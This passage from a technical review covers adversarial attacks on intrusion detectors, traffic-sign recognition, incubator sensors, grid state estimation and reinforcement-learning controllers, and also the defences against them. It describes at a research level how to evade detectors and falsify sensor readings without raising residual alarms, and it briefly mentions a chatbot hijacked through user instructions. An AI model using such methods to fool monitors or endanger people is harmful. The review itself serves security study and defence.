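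Before the attack, all four kinds of defending model had precision, recall and F1 scores above 90%. Afterwards, XGBoost (a gradient boosting program) detected 14% of distributed denial-of-service flows on BoT-IoT, down from 100%, and 38% on ToN-IoT, down from 96%. Detection of backdoor traffic, which gives an intruder continuing access to a machine, fell from over 90% to under 10% for every model. Averaged over the four substitutes that the attacker might use, overall detection was as follows:

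| Defender's model | Detection rate under attack |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 49% |
| Decision tree | 52% |
| Random forest | 53% |
| XGBoost | 64% |

The random forest did no worse than the other models in this table, which adds to the doubt about its sharp drop in performance in Raj's experiment. The datasets and attacks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. The attacker also didn't need to guess the defender's type of model, because a random forest was the most damaging substitute against all four models.

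This is the more worrying of the two results, because the attacker needs little. But the test was easier than a real attack, since both halves of each dataset come from the same laboratory network, with the same devices and attacks. A real outsider would have to build a copy of the target's network from public information, and could easily get a firmware version wrong or miss a second camera. The earlier results suggest that such differences matter a great deal, as detectors moved between networks sometimes performed little better than chance.

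Debicha and colleagues also describe the changes as subtle, with average differences in duration of between 0.10 and 1.05 seconds on ToN-IoT. An added second is negligible in a ten-minute flow, but it would cut the rate of a ten-packet flow lasting a hundredth of a second from 1,000 packets per second to about 10. The attacker might compensate by opening more flows, but these would be visible in other features. The algorithm works on flow records, and a detection rate alone can't show whether the slower flood would still bring down its target.

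### Attacks built from packets and timing

You et al. avoid impossible rows of features by starting from the packets. A reinforcement learning program builds each flow one packet at a time, setting the header length, payload length, delay and control flags, and software then calculates the flow's features from the packets. The program receives a reward for evading the detector and for keeping the properties the attack requires, such as a high rate for a fast flood. The flows evaded detection 92.78% of the time on average.

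This way of constructing traffic is more realistic, but the attacker needs access to the detector and feedback from it, which raises the problem of queries again. The datasets, CIC-UNSW-NB15, CIC-DDoS2019 and CIC-IDS-2017, also contain general network traffic, so the attack's success rate against IoT detectors could be different. Its success on these datasets does show that the restrictions on traffic don't protect a detector by themselves.

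An attack can also change when packets arrive without changing their contents. Many industrial detectors collect packets into time windows and calculate features for each window. Suppose a detector uses ten-second windows, and a suspicious burst of 30 packets is due just before one of them ends. Delaying half the burst slightly puts 15 packets in each of two windows, and neither window may look unusual. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, tested an attack of this kind on a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network, using ToN-IoT and CIC IIoT 2025, a newer industrial dataset.

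The researchers' attacker shifts the timing of its own packets within the flow's existing variation, relying on an estimate of the window length. It makes no queries, trains no substitute model and needs no recording of normal traffic. Detection got worse for flows with enough packets to redistribute but hardly changed for the others, as one would expect, since a flow of two packets leaves little to move. A query-based attack that the researchers ran for comparison fooled the models more often but needed many queries for every window.

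The weaker attack may matter more in practice because almost any hijacked device could attempt it. It also has a natural weakness in its dependence on where the windows begin and end, so a defender could try overlapping windows or unpredictable boundaries. (Other remedies include training on adversarial examples.)

### Does this happen outside laboratories?

All of these attackers were researchers. In November 2023, Tuovinen and Halunen searched six public databases of incidents and vulnerabilities to find out what real attackers do (*What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*). They counted a case as fully relevant if it was a reliably reported real event in which an intruder deliberately exploited a weakness in the AI component itself and demonstrable harm followed.

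The researchers found six such cases, none involving a network intrusion detector. Trolls taught a Twitter bot called Tay to produce hate speech, and users hijacked another bot by giving it instructions. People altered posts and videos to get past content filters on Facebook and TikTok. Fraudsters fooled the facial recognition in a Chinese tax system and obtained $77 million through false invoices. In the sixth case, someone planted malicious code in a component used by PyTorch, a machine-learning library. This looks like an ordinary software attack and arguably does not meet their own test.

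Another 27 cases were partially relevant and 8 possibly so. Most of the partial ones were demonstrations by people without malicious intent. The wider group included evasion of spam filters and of the malware detectors in security software, which are the systems on the list most similar to an intrusion detector.

Tuovinen and Halunen suspect that four possible reasons all contributed to the low number: such attacks may be rare, victims may not report them, the reports may be stored elsewhere, or the keyword search may have missed them. The search found no relevant cases in the two general cybersecurity databases, perhaps because their editors don't treat a model's mistakes as vulnerabilities.

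When an adversarial example fools an intrusion detector, the detector raises no alarm. If the victim later discovers the break-in, an investigator would need the original traffic and the model as it was at the time to work out why the detector missed it. A household has neither, and many companies probably don't keep both. The incident would then enter a database as a hijacked camera, with no mention of the detector. The search is therefore evidence that few cases are known, but only weak evidence that attacks are rare. It also covers nothing after November 2023.

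Records of ordinary IoT attacks from the security company Zscaler do not suggest that attackers calculate gradients to evade detectors. Pogorelec (2026), in *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*, reports that Zscaler blocked 7.4 million malware transactions involving IoT devices between September 2025 and August 2026. Mirai, malware that first appeared a decade ago, accounted for 92.9% of the unique payloads. The traffic included attempts to exploit a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers, probably from attackers scanning for unpatched equipment. One campaign against a German chemical manufacturer tried the same set of vulnerabilities repeatedly.

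Zscaler sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits when the threat looks large. Its data also cover only its own customers, who are not typical households. "Unique payloads" counts different files rather than attacks, which inflates the share of malware families with many variants. The most serious limitation is that the figures include only attacks that Zscaler blocked. They show that crude methods are still common, but they can't show that subtle ones are rare, because an attack that evaded detection would not be counted.

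*Mirai and Its Heirs*, from Censys, another security company, explains why crude methods persist. Mirai searched the internet for devices with default passwords and unpatched services, and its descendants still target the same kinds of router, recorder and camera this way. According to Censys, the attacks have become no more sophisticated, even though the number of targets has grown. Attackers don't need to disguise their traffic on networks that have no detector.

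Some attackers avoid detection by more conventional means. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals move deeper into networks, hiding in edge infrastructure* (2026) summarises a report by Lumen, another company that sells security services. The report describes intruders who work from routers and VPN gateways (devices that give remote users access to a network), where standard security tools don't reach. By 2025, 91% of organisations ran monitoring software on their computers, but on average it covered only 72% of the relevant devices, so attackers could hide on the rest without knowing how any detection model worked.

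Nozomi Networks' *KATARU* and *Tengu* describe two newer malware families related to Mirai that encrypt the traffic between a hijacked device and its controller and check whether someone is analysing them. Encryption hides the content of packets but not their number, size or timing, so a detector can still use these flow features. Attackers may therefore have a reason to alter them next.

Such habits are not clearly distinct from adversarial examples. An intruder who slows a search to stay below a fixed limit of 20 addresses a minute may also evade a learned detector without knowing that it exists. An investigator who saw only the traffic couldn't distinguish this from an evasion calculated with a substitute model. Slow searches, altered timing and imitation of normal traffic are therefore worth testing even if nobody ever runs PGD against a home router. In most households, however, an intruder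 is more likely to get in through an unpatched camera that still has its original password.

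## Deceived sensors and the controllers that act on them

An attacker can mislead a model without accessing its network by changing what its sensors detect. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects false readings as well as true ones. Such attacks are most dangerous when a program responds by operating equipment rather than alerting a person, because it may switch on a heater, for example, before anyone checks the reading.

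### Stickers on road signs

Researchers have repeatedly used stickers to hide road signs from image-recognition models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether this works on cars that people buy. They reproduced three published attacks and drove four popular car models past altered STOP and 25 mph signs. They didn't know how the cars' systems worked, so they designed the stickers to fool two public image-recognition models and hoped they would also fool the cars.

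The tests took place on sunny afternoons in an empty rooftop car park. The cars approached the signs at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, with three runs for each combination of car, sign and attack. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed in every run. In the other two, it hid a STOP sign from one of the cars all three times. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfers between models.

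Wang's team suspects that the cars' memory is one reason. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had passed it, even when the researchers showed it for one second and then hid it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, the sticker has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the sticker works 90% of the time at each, independently, it succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. A fake sign needs to work only once, so even one that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

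Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the car that missed the STOP sign had memory. The commercial models may also differ too much from the public ones for the attacks to transfer.

Fake signs have done better. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97% success rate on commercial cars, with ten runs per scenario, again on a sunny afternoon. An attack counted as successful if the car's display showed a false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" sign, so the result doesn't show whether a car would have braked.

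Ambient light can also determine whether an attack succeeds. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) describes an attack that uses a lamp to hide signs. Its success rate against one model fell from 92% at 200 lux, roughly the light in a living room, to 31% at 3,000 lux. Wang's car park was at least eight times brighter than 3,000 lux.

### An incubator heated by radio waves

Many electronic thermometers produce a tiny voltage, which an amplifier enlarges before a chip converts it to a number. The amplifier is not perfectly linear, so its output includes a small term proportional to the square of the input. A radio wave V cos(ωt) averages zero, but its square averages V²/2. A wave that reaches the amplifier can therefore add a constant voltage to the output, which the chip can't distinguish from a change in temperature.

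In *Trick or Heat?*, Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) used this effect on an infant incubator. With a 4-watt transmitter in the open air, 1.9 metres away, they made the incubator heat its cabin to 38.5 °C. From 1 metre away, they made it cool the cabin to 29 °C. Both temperatures are dangerous for a newborn, but the automatic temperature alarms did not sound.

To overheat an incubator, the attacker has to make its temperature reading too low. If a nurse sets the incubator to 36 °C and the reading is 2.5 degrees low, the heater runs until the display shows 36 °C and the cabin is at 38.5 °C. An alarm that uses the same sensor also receives a reading of 36 °C.

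The attacker must stand close by with a transmitter and, at first, watch the display or indicator lights while adjusting the signal. Tu and colleagues argue that radio waves pass through walls and that stronger equipment could do more, but the published distances are for open air. They also found that laboratory heating equipment and 3D printers acted on the false readings. Filters and shielding give only limited protection, so the researchers propose a cheap circuit that detects the interference and signals to the software that the thermometer's readings are unreliable.

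Microphones rely on similar electronics. Tu's team cites work in which interference entering through a smartphone's charging port affected its microphone. Drowning out speech would be a nuisance, but interference that could imitate a spoken command might operate any device the phone controls.

### Combining several sensors

An obvious remedy is to use more than one sensor. Sensor fusion combines several readings into one estimate, often a weighted average

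x̂ = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to 1/σᵢ²,

where σᵢ is the typical error of sensor i and the weights add up to 1. If two thermometers have typical errors of 0.5 and 1 degree, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and readings of 20 and 21 give an estimate of 20.2. These weights are the best choice against independent random errors. They also tell an attacker which sensor to go for, since a false 5 degrees on the more accurate one moves the estimate by 4.

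Electricity grids use a more elaborate version. Meters measure power at many points, and the laws of physics relate the readings to one another. In the simplest form, z = Hx + e, where z is the list of readings, x the unknown state of the grid, e the measurement errors, and H a table of numbers that gives the readings each state should produce. The operator's software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings and computes the residual r = z − Hx̂, the difference between the actual readings and those x̂ should produce. A large residual triggers an alarm.

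For example, three meters at a junction measure the power in line A, the power in line B and their total. The true values are 30, 20 and 50, and the alarm sounds if the length of the residual exceeds 3.

| Readings: A, B, total | Estimate for A | Length of residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 50 | 30 | 0 | No |
| 40, 20, 50 | 36.7 | 5.8 | Yes |
| 40, 20, 60 | 40 | 0 | No |

An attacker who changes only meter A triggers the alarm, because 40 and 20 don't add up to 50. If the attacker also changes the total, the readings agree again, but the estimate for A is wrong by the full 10. The same attack works on a grid of any size. If the attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any false change of state, the best estimate becomes x̂ + c. The new residual is (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c), which equals the original residual, z − Hx̂.

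The test detects only readings that contradict each other, so it misses false readings that are consistent. A meter that the attacker can't reach can reveal them. With a second, protected meter on line A that still reads 30, the residual in the last row of the table would be 7.7, which would trigger an alarm, but the operator would still have to find out which meters were wrong.

The attacker needs some knowledge of H and control of the right meters. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds that false readings must obey physical limits and go unnoticed by both operators and existing detectors. Outside power grids, *Graph-Native Attention Acceleration for Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) considers attackers who shift a temperature reading by 2 °C or hold a valve in one position, and who falsify several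 points at once to avoid residual alarms.

Some attacks could disrupt a power grid even if every meter reported correctly. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that the European grid could lose synchronisation if malware altered the power consumption of more than 2.5 million devices.

### Eight devices out of twenty

An attacker who controls too few devices to make all the readings agree should wait for moments when the honest sensors disagree. Suppose a fusion centre takes a majority vote among 20 sensors, 8 of them hijacked. If the 12 honest sensors split 11 to 1, the hijacked ones can't change the result, because joining the minority gives it only 9 votes against 11. If the honest sensors split 9 to 3, the hijacked ones can join the minority and win by 11 to 9.

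Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning based Partial-model Attack in IoT*, simulated an attacker of this kind. The fusion centre used a learned classifier instead of a vote. The attacker didn't know how the classifier worked, but had the hijacked devices' readings and the centre's past decisions, and trained a neural network to predict the decisions from the readings. The attacker then used the network's confidence to help choose when to send false data. With 8 of 20 devices hijacked, 83% of the attacks reversed the centre's decision at a confidence threshold of 0.7, and 72% did at a threshold of 0.75.

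These percentages cover only the rounds in which the attacker acted. If that was one round in ten, 83% would mean that about 8% of all decisions were reversed. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether a higher threshold leads to more or fewer attacks, so the best setting is hard to interpret. The data were random numbers drawn from two bell curves, not readings from real sensors.

Luo and colleagues call 8 out of 20 a small part, but it is 40%, the kind of share that Shejwalkar's team considered implausible for a billion phones. It is less implausible for 20 identical sensors in one factory. Luo and colleagues suggest keeping the centre's decisions private so that an attacker has nothing to learn from. This would work for decisions that stay in a database, but an attacker could observe the effect of one that opens a valve or switches on a light.

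### How one false reading spreads

Engineers have used reinforcement learning in heating and cooling systems since at least 2006, according to *A Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Building Energy Management* (2019). For a heating controller, the state might be the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the time. The policy is the rule that selects an action for each state. In Q-learning, the policy is normally to take the action with the highest estimate Q(s, a).

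Suppose the home's thermostat decides every 15 minutes how much to heat the room. Its policy is to leave the heating off at 20 degrees or above, which lets the room cool by half a degree, and to use full heat at 17 degrees, which warms the room by 3 degrees.

The room is at 20 when a single false reading of 17 arrives. The thermostat switches to full heat and the room reaches 23. It then takes six more decisions, or an hour and a half, for the room to cool back to 20. Every reading after the false one is correct, so checking those six would reveal nothing wrong.

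The controller chooses a = π(s + δ), where π is the policy, s the true state and δ the falsification, but the next state depends on a and the true s. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model by Zhang and colleagues, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, that formalises this split. An intrusion detector that misclassifies one flow can still classify the next one correctly, but in reinforcement learning disturbances compound from step to step, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) cites work by Lin and colleagues in which small disturbances at critical moments were enough to lead a program into a bad course of action.

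The damage lasts longer if the thermostat is still learning. It records that full heat at 17 degrees made the room too hot. Say its estimate for that action was 5, the overheated room earned a reward of −3, and the best estimate in the next state is 2. With the learning rate of 0.1 and discount of 0.9 used earlier, the new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × (−3 + 1.8 − 5) = 4.38. If the estimate for low heat at 17 degrees is 4.5, the thermostat will choose low heat the next time the room really is that cold.

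An attacker with physical access can cause similar damage without falsifying any sensor data. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) describes attacks that briefly disturb a chip's power supply or clock while the chip calculates a reward or updates an estimate. The corrupted values stay in memory and can degrade the policy permanently.

### Tests with disturbed readings

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, measured the effect on a simulated building in a Californian August, so the controller was cooling and not heating. It tried to keep four zones between 19 and 24 °C at low cost. The researchers replaced some of the temperature readings with random values between 10 and 40 degrees. Their defence predicts the current temperature from earlier data, and a second network chooses between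 the prediction and the sensor. The table shows how often one of the zones was outside the comfort range, along with the building's energy cost:

| Readings replaced | Ordinary controller | Cost | With the defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 258 | 0.3% | 259 |
| 10% | 6.3% | 246 | 0.3% | 259 |
| 40% | 30.6% | 221 | 0.1% | 302 |
| 80% | 59.6% | 188 | 0.1% | 321 |

As the ordinary controller's performance worsened, its energy costs fell because it was failing to cool the building, so the energy bill alone would have been misleading. The defence kept the zone comfortable, but at the highest fault rate the building's costs were 24% above normal.

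Random values between 10 and 40 are fairly easy to recognise, and errors that lasted longer were harder to handle. When faults began with a probability of 10% and lasted five minutes, the worst zone was outside the range 43% of the time without the defence and 18% with it. The method also assumes that the building's first days of data are clean. The predictor would learn a steady error of 2 degrees if it had been present since installation.

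More recent experiments concern traffic lights. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, simulated a junction in Cologne where a learned controller relies on reports from vehicles. The attacker could invent up to ten waiting cars per lane, on one of the four roads only. The waits are averages over all vehicles:

| Situation | Average wait |
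|---|---|
| Learned controller, no attack | 5.3 s |
| Random numbers of invented cars | 9.8 s |
| Attacker with a substitute model | 15.4 s |
| Attacker with full knowledge of the controller | 17.0 s |
| Attacker who always reports the maximum | 17.5 s |
| Fixed timer, no attack | 38.9 s |

The full-knowledge figure comes from a separate set of runs. Knowing how the controller worked barely helped the attacker, because the only possible move was to exaggerate the queue, which anyone could guess. In the attacks on traffic features, by contrast, the attacker had to work out whether to raise or lower each number. The controller gave the attacker's road more green time, so the wait there fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the wait on the other three roads rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds.

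The deceived controller still did much better than the fixed timer. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested broader disturbances and found that learned controllers often lost this advantage. On simulated traffic from Hangzhou, the average journey took 407 seconds with the fixed timer. With a learned controller called Advanced-CoLight, it took between 442 and 568 seconds across all the disturbances. The fixed timer uses no sensors, so false readings can't make it worse, which makes it a useful fallback.

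MDRC reconstructs the true traffic state before the controller acts, which reduced those journey times to between 339 and 370 seconds. An earlier defence performed slightly better against the disturbances tailored to the controller. MDRC also relies on another system to detect suspect readings first, so false readings that agree with one another might never trigger it.

Li and colleagues also connected their equipment to a real junction for nine hours, and it produced a decision in 99.8% of cycles. That run tested speed and reliability but did not test resistance to attack. They tested recovery separately, on an hour of recorded data with half the detector channels switched off.

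### Safeguards and what they assume

One way to protect a working system is to change its policy only where there is enough evidence. Wu describes a method by Laroche and colleagues in which a program learns from stored records instead of experimenting, and can change the old policy only where it has enough of them. A thermostat with 400 records of mild evenings and 3 of nights at −15 °C would change its behaviour only on mild evenings. However, the method doesn't check whether the records are true, so an attacker who supplies enough false records of cold nights can change the policy for those nights too.

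Other researchers prove that a controller is stable by finding a function V that measures the distance from the target and showing that V shrinks with each step. For a thermostat set to 20 degrees, V could be (T − 20)², where T is the temperature. If the room goes from 23 to 22, V falls from 9 to 4. Wu's example is a method by Berkenkamp and colleagues that learns how a system behaves and gives such a guarantee with high probability. But if the thermometer reads 3 degrees low, the controller would bring the reading to 20 and the calculated V to zero while the room was actually at 23, where the true V is 9.

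A third safeguard keeps a controller within fixed limits while it experiments. Dean and colleagues, also in Wu's survey, studied such controllers, which add small random variations to their actions to learn how a system responds. If the limits apply to sensor readings, a sensor error shifts them. When a thermometer reads 3 degrees high, a permitted range of 19 to 21 degrees allows actual temperatures of 16 to 18. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) presents an attack on robot controllers designed to respect safety limits. The attacker can prepare it using only recordings of safe operation, but must be able to read and replace the controller's observations while the controller runs.

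In their basic forms, all three safeguards assume that sensor readings have not been falsified. Vu and Doan (2026), in *Fixed-Time Resilient Integral Reinforcement Learning for Input-Constrained Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, derive a guarantee that allows for false data: the system will reach a region around its target within a fixed time, wherever it starts, despite the attack and other disturbances. They demonstrate it on a two-link robot arm. If an attacker could replace every reading with arbitrary values, the controller would have no information about the real system and no guarantee could hold, so the assumptions about the attack matter as much as the theorem.

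An independent cut-off is the simplest safeguard and probably the most useful. A metal strip that bends with heat and breaks a circuit at 38 degrees has no amplifier that radio waves could disturb and no software that could act on a false reading. The incubator example shows that the cut-off must not share a sensor with the controller. It should also be impossible to disable over the network.

A cut-off protects only against the danger its designer anticipated. In the incubator, this one would stop the overheating but not the cooling to 29 °C, which switching off the heater would make worse. Similarly, the commercial signal controller in Li's test enforces its own limits on phases and timing, whatever the learning program recommends, which can prevent conflicting green lights. But in the Cologne simulation, the attack tripled the average wait even though every phase available to the controller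 was free of conflicts.

### When the average looks good

Safeguards need testing, but the average score is a poor measure when a few bad runs cause most of the harm. Suppose a controller scores 10 in eight runs, 2 in one and −30 in another, for a mean of (80 + 2 − 30)/10 = 5.2. A controller that scores 5 every time has a lower mean, but most people would prefer it for an incubator because it never has a very bad run.

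Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean result of the worst runs, here the worst fifth of the ten. The first controller's CVaR is (2 − 30)/2 = −14, and the dull controller's is 5. The choice of a fifth is arbitrary, and with the worst tenth the first controller's CVaR would be −30. Laroche and colleagues used CVaR to judge whether their method was safe in bad cases as well as on average.

Ten runs are too few to estimate the risk of rare disasters well. A disaster that happens once in a hundred runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in ten, and then the CVaR won't reflect it. Runs with accurate sensor readings also don't show how the controller behaves under attack, so the test needs some runs with false readings.

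The scores must come from a trustworthy source. In the Cologne simulation, Saleh's team calculated waiting times from the true positions of the cars. In a real building, the scores can come only from sensors, and if the thermometer reads low, a run that overheated the room could get the maximum score of 10.

### Learning by trial where people can be hurt

Reinforcement learning has an ethical problem even when every sensor reading is correct. To find out whether an action is better than the usual one, the program has to try it, and the people nearby bear the consequences. A thermostat that makes 1% of its quarter-hourly decisions at random runs about one experiment a day. In a living room, the result is a slightly cold evening. But 10,000 such homes run 9,600 experiments a day, and an outcome that happens once in 100,000 tries would occur about every ten days.

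The buyer of a learning thermostat can agree to its experiments if the manufacturer explains them, but children and guests usually haven't been asked. Drivers can't opt out of experiments at a junction, and a baby in an incubator can't consent. The benefits may also go to other people, since later customers receive a policy whose training made earlier customers uncomfortable.

Refusing to experiment also has drawbacks. In the Cologne simulation, drivers waited seven times as long at the fixed timer as at the learned controller. Conventional equipment can also do harm without being attacked. Tu and colleagues mention a baby who died when an incubator overheated and the nurses in a noisy ward didn't hear the alarm sounding. A better controller might prevent deaths like this, and an absolute ban on learning from experience would give up that chance.

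Much of the trial and error can be done safely in simulation or on stored records. Xu and colleagues, for instance, trained their temperature predictor on several days of data from a simple on-off controller, with help from a rough physical model of the building. But a simulation leaves things out, so the first use in a real building is still an experiment. It should start in a few places, with the cut-offs installed, a person able to take over, and a stopping rule written beforehand. Experiments that risk injury should meet a stricter standard than those that risk only a cold evening, because an injury often can't be put right. They need a far stronger justification than lower energy bills.

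The reward also sets a price on harm. In Xu and colleagues' controller, one zone being one degree outside the comfort range at a decision counts as much as 0.625 units of money. That may be reasonable for an office, but the same degree matters far more for an elderly resident in a heatwave, who probably doesn't know that this weighting exists.

Raising the penalty for serious harm is sensible but not enough, because a controller that learns purely by trial and error receives the penalty only after it has taken the harmful action. Engineers therefore have to build in fixed limits that guard against known dangers before the controller starts learning.

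## Defences against adversarial inputs, and how they are tested

A cut-off switch can stop a heater acting on manipulated input, but an intrusion detector has no similar safeguard. If it gives an altered network flow a low score, no alarm sounds and usually nobody looks at the flow again. Researchers have therefore tried to make the models themselves harder to fool. Some published scores for these defences are above 99%, but few come from tests in which the attacker knew about the defence.

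### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the flows in the training data. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the worst change an attacker could make within a limit ε:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

E is the average over the training examples. As before, θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the change to flow x, and L for the loss when the correct label is y. Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a deep network, so the training program approximates it with an attack, usually PGD. For each batch of flows, it does the following:

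1. Run PGD against the current model to find a harmful change to each flow.
2. Keep the correct labels, so that an altered attack still counts as an attack.
3. Adjust θ to reduce the loss on the altered flows.
4. Move on to the next batch and attack the updated model.

In adversarial training, each attack step takes one gradient calculation, and so does each update to the model's weights. With ten attack steps per batch, training needs about eleven times as many gradient calculations as usual, so a two-hour run would take about 22 hours. FGSM uses one step and only doubles the number of calculations, but a model trained against it may still fail against PGD.

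Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary traffic. For example, a detector might raise an alarm when the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + b is above 0. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.1 can lower a flow's score by 0.35, from 0.3 to −0.05, and avoid the alarm. Training could restore the alarm by raising b by 0.1, but this raises every other score too, so a normal flow that used to score −0.06 would now set off a false alarm. It would be better to rely less on the features that an attacker can change, if the others carry enough information.

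Chen, Gungor and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, measured these gains and losses on several datasets. On UNSW-NB15, a mixture of real and synthetic network traffic, the best single defence was PGD training. On WUSTL-IIoT, from an industrial test bed, it was TRADES, a variant that penalises the model when its prediction for an altered flow differs from its prediction for the original. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the classes:

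| Test data | UNSW-NB15, no defence | With PGD training | WUSTL-IIoT, no defence | With TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.7% | 88.7% | 94.2% | 94.8% |
| PGD | 30.8% | 74.1% | 28.9% | 67.2% |
| ZOO, which uses only queries | 83.5% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 94.8% |
| DeepFool | 10.8% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Performance on unaltered data fell by two points in one case and not at all in the other, a small loss compared with the gains against PGD. However, the industrial detector remained almost useless against DeepFool.

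DeepFool looks for the shortest change that crosses the model's decision boundary, and its usual form does not limit the change to any single feature. To remove the alarm in the three-feature example, it would lower x₁ by 0.114, raise x₂ by 0.057 and lower x₃ by 0.029. This move is shorter overall than changing all three features by 0.086, but it changes x₁ by more than the training limit of 0.1, and training within a set of limits gives no assurance about changes outside them.

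### Examples for models without gradients

Tree models have no usable gradients, so their adversarial examples have to come from another source, such as the neural network that Raj and colleagues used. Gurung, Ghimire and Amsaad (2025), in *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training*, report using FGSM on XGBoost. Accuracy was 95.4% on clean data and 39.4% under attack, and training on altered flows brought it back to 94.6%. The recovery is hard to interpret because the paper gives the FGSM formula but doesn't explain where the gradients came from or how large the changes to the flows were.

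Such a good score may have another explanation. FGSM can produce impossible values, such as 10.3 packets, and a tree could learn to recognise them. That would help it in the test but not against an attacker who sends whole packets. The detector also found only 30% of man-in-the-middle attacks in clean data, a weakness that the overall accuracy does not show.

Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification*, warn that training a model on unrealistic examples can accidentally poison it. Their rules for altering network flows keep the flows valid and working as attacks. For example, the shortest gap between packets can't exceed the longest, and in a fast flood it can't exceed the highest value recorded for that kind of attack.

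Their method, A2PM, learns the ranges and combinations of values in each class and makes changes that fit them. It needs only the model's predicted classes, not its gradients, and it tries up to 30 times per flow. As a defence, the researchers added one altered copy of each malicious flow to the training data. When the task was to separate attacks from normal traffic, LightGBM, another gradient boosting program, scored 26.0% under attack on Bot-IoT before the extra training. Afterwards, it and the two other supervised models scored over 97%.

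These scores leave out normal flows, so in this test they are detection rates, and a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. This makes the best result hard to judge. An isolation forest, a tree method that looks for unusual flows, kept a score of 99.98% on IoT-23 throughout the attack. The researchers chose the models' settings based on F1 scores, which discourages indiscriminate alarms, but the published accuracies don't show how many normal flows the retrained models flagged.

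### Cleaning the input

An engineer can try to remove the attacker's changes before the model receives the flow, instead of changing the model. Feature squeezing does this by reducing the precision of the features, for example by rounding each one to the nearest 0.1. If an attacker moves a value from 0.50 to 0.52, rounding restores the original. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can move it to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, so the defence enlarges the change.

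*DYNAMITE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the SAGE team, reports that feature squeezing was the best single defence on WUSTL-IIoT, raising the average F1 score over six attacks from 32% to 59%. The score was 72% against PGD but only 6% against DeepFool.

### Looking for altered inputs

A separate detector can leave the classifier as it is and look for signs that someone has altered the input. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* looks for these signs in explanations of the classifier's output. SHAP is a method that splits a prediction into contributions from the features:

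f(x) ≈ φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M,

where φ₀ is the model's average output and φⱼ is the contribution of feature j. The list of contributions is the flow's fingerprint, z. A change that looks minor in the features can be obvious in the fingerprint. In unaltered flows, for example, the time between packets ranked 33rd of 39 features by importance, but under FGSM it ranked second.

The researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on fingerprints of unaltered flows. It reconstructs familiar fingerprints well and strange ones badly. If ẑ is the reconstruction, the system flags a flow as altered when ‖z − ẑ‖² exceeds 0.02, a limit based on the 99th percentile of the errors on clean validation data. The researchers tested it on CIC-IoT2023, with 10,000 unaltered flows and 10,000 altered by each attack:

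| | Unaltered flows flagged | FGSM missed | PGD missed | DeepFool missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint detector | 45 | 52 | 0 | 96 |
| Adversarially trained baseline | 265 | 1,023 | 790 | 3,351 |

These results are excellent but call for caution. The paper describes the baseline in one place as trained on FGSM examples and in another as trained only on clean data, so its failure against DeepFool is weak evidence about adversarial training. The published SHAP values for FGSM and DeepFool are also identical for all 39 features. Two attacks that work so differently should not produce identical values, so this may be a copying error.

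As described, the method takes fingerprints only from malicious flows, so the 10,000 unaltered test flows may all have been malicious too. If so, the 45 mistakes don't show how often the system would flag normal traffic. Even at the same 0.45% rate, a home with 10,000 normal flows a day would get 45 false flags daily.

### Several models at once

An ensemble combines several models, often by majority vote. Suppose an altered flow has a 30% chance of fooling each of three detectors. If their failures are independent, the flow fools at least two of them, and therefore the majority vote, with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%. If the same flows fool all three, the probability is still 30% and the extra models don't help. Independence is an optimistic assumption because adversarial examples often transfer between models, as they did in Debicha's experiment.

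Combining models with different designs might still help. Raj and colleagues noticed that under PGD their LSTM was better at recognising normal traffic, while their other network was better at recognising two kinds of scan. They suggest combining the two but have not tried it. An attacker could respond by running PGD on the combined score.

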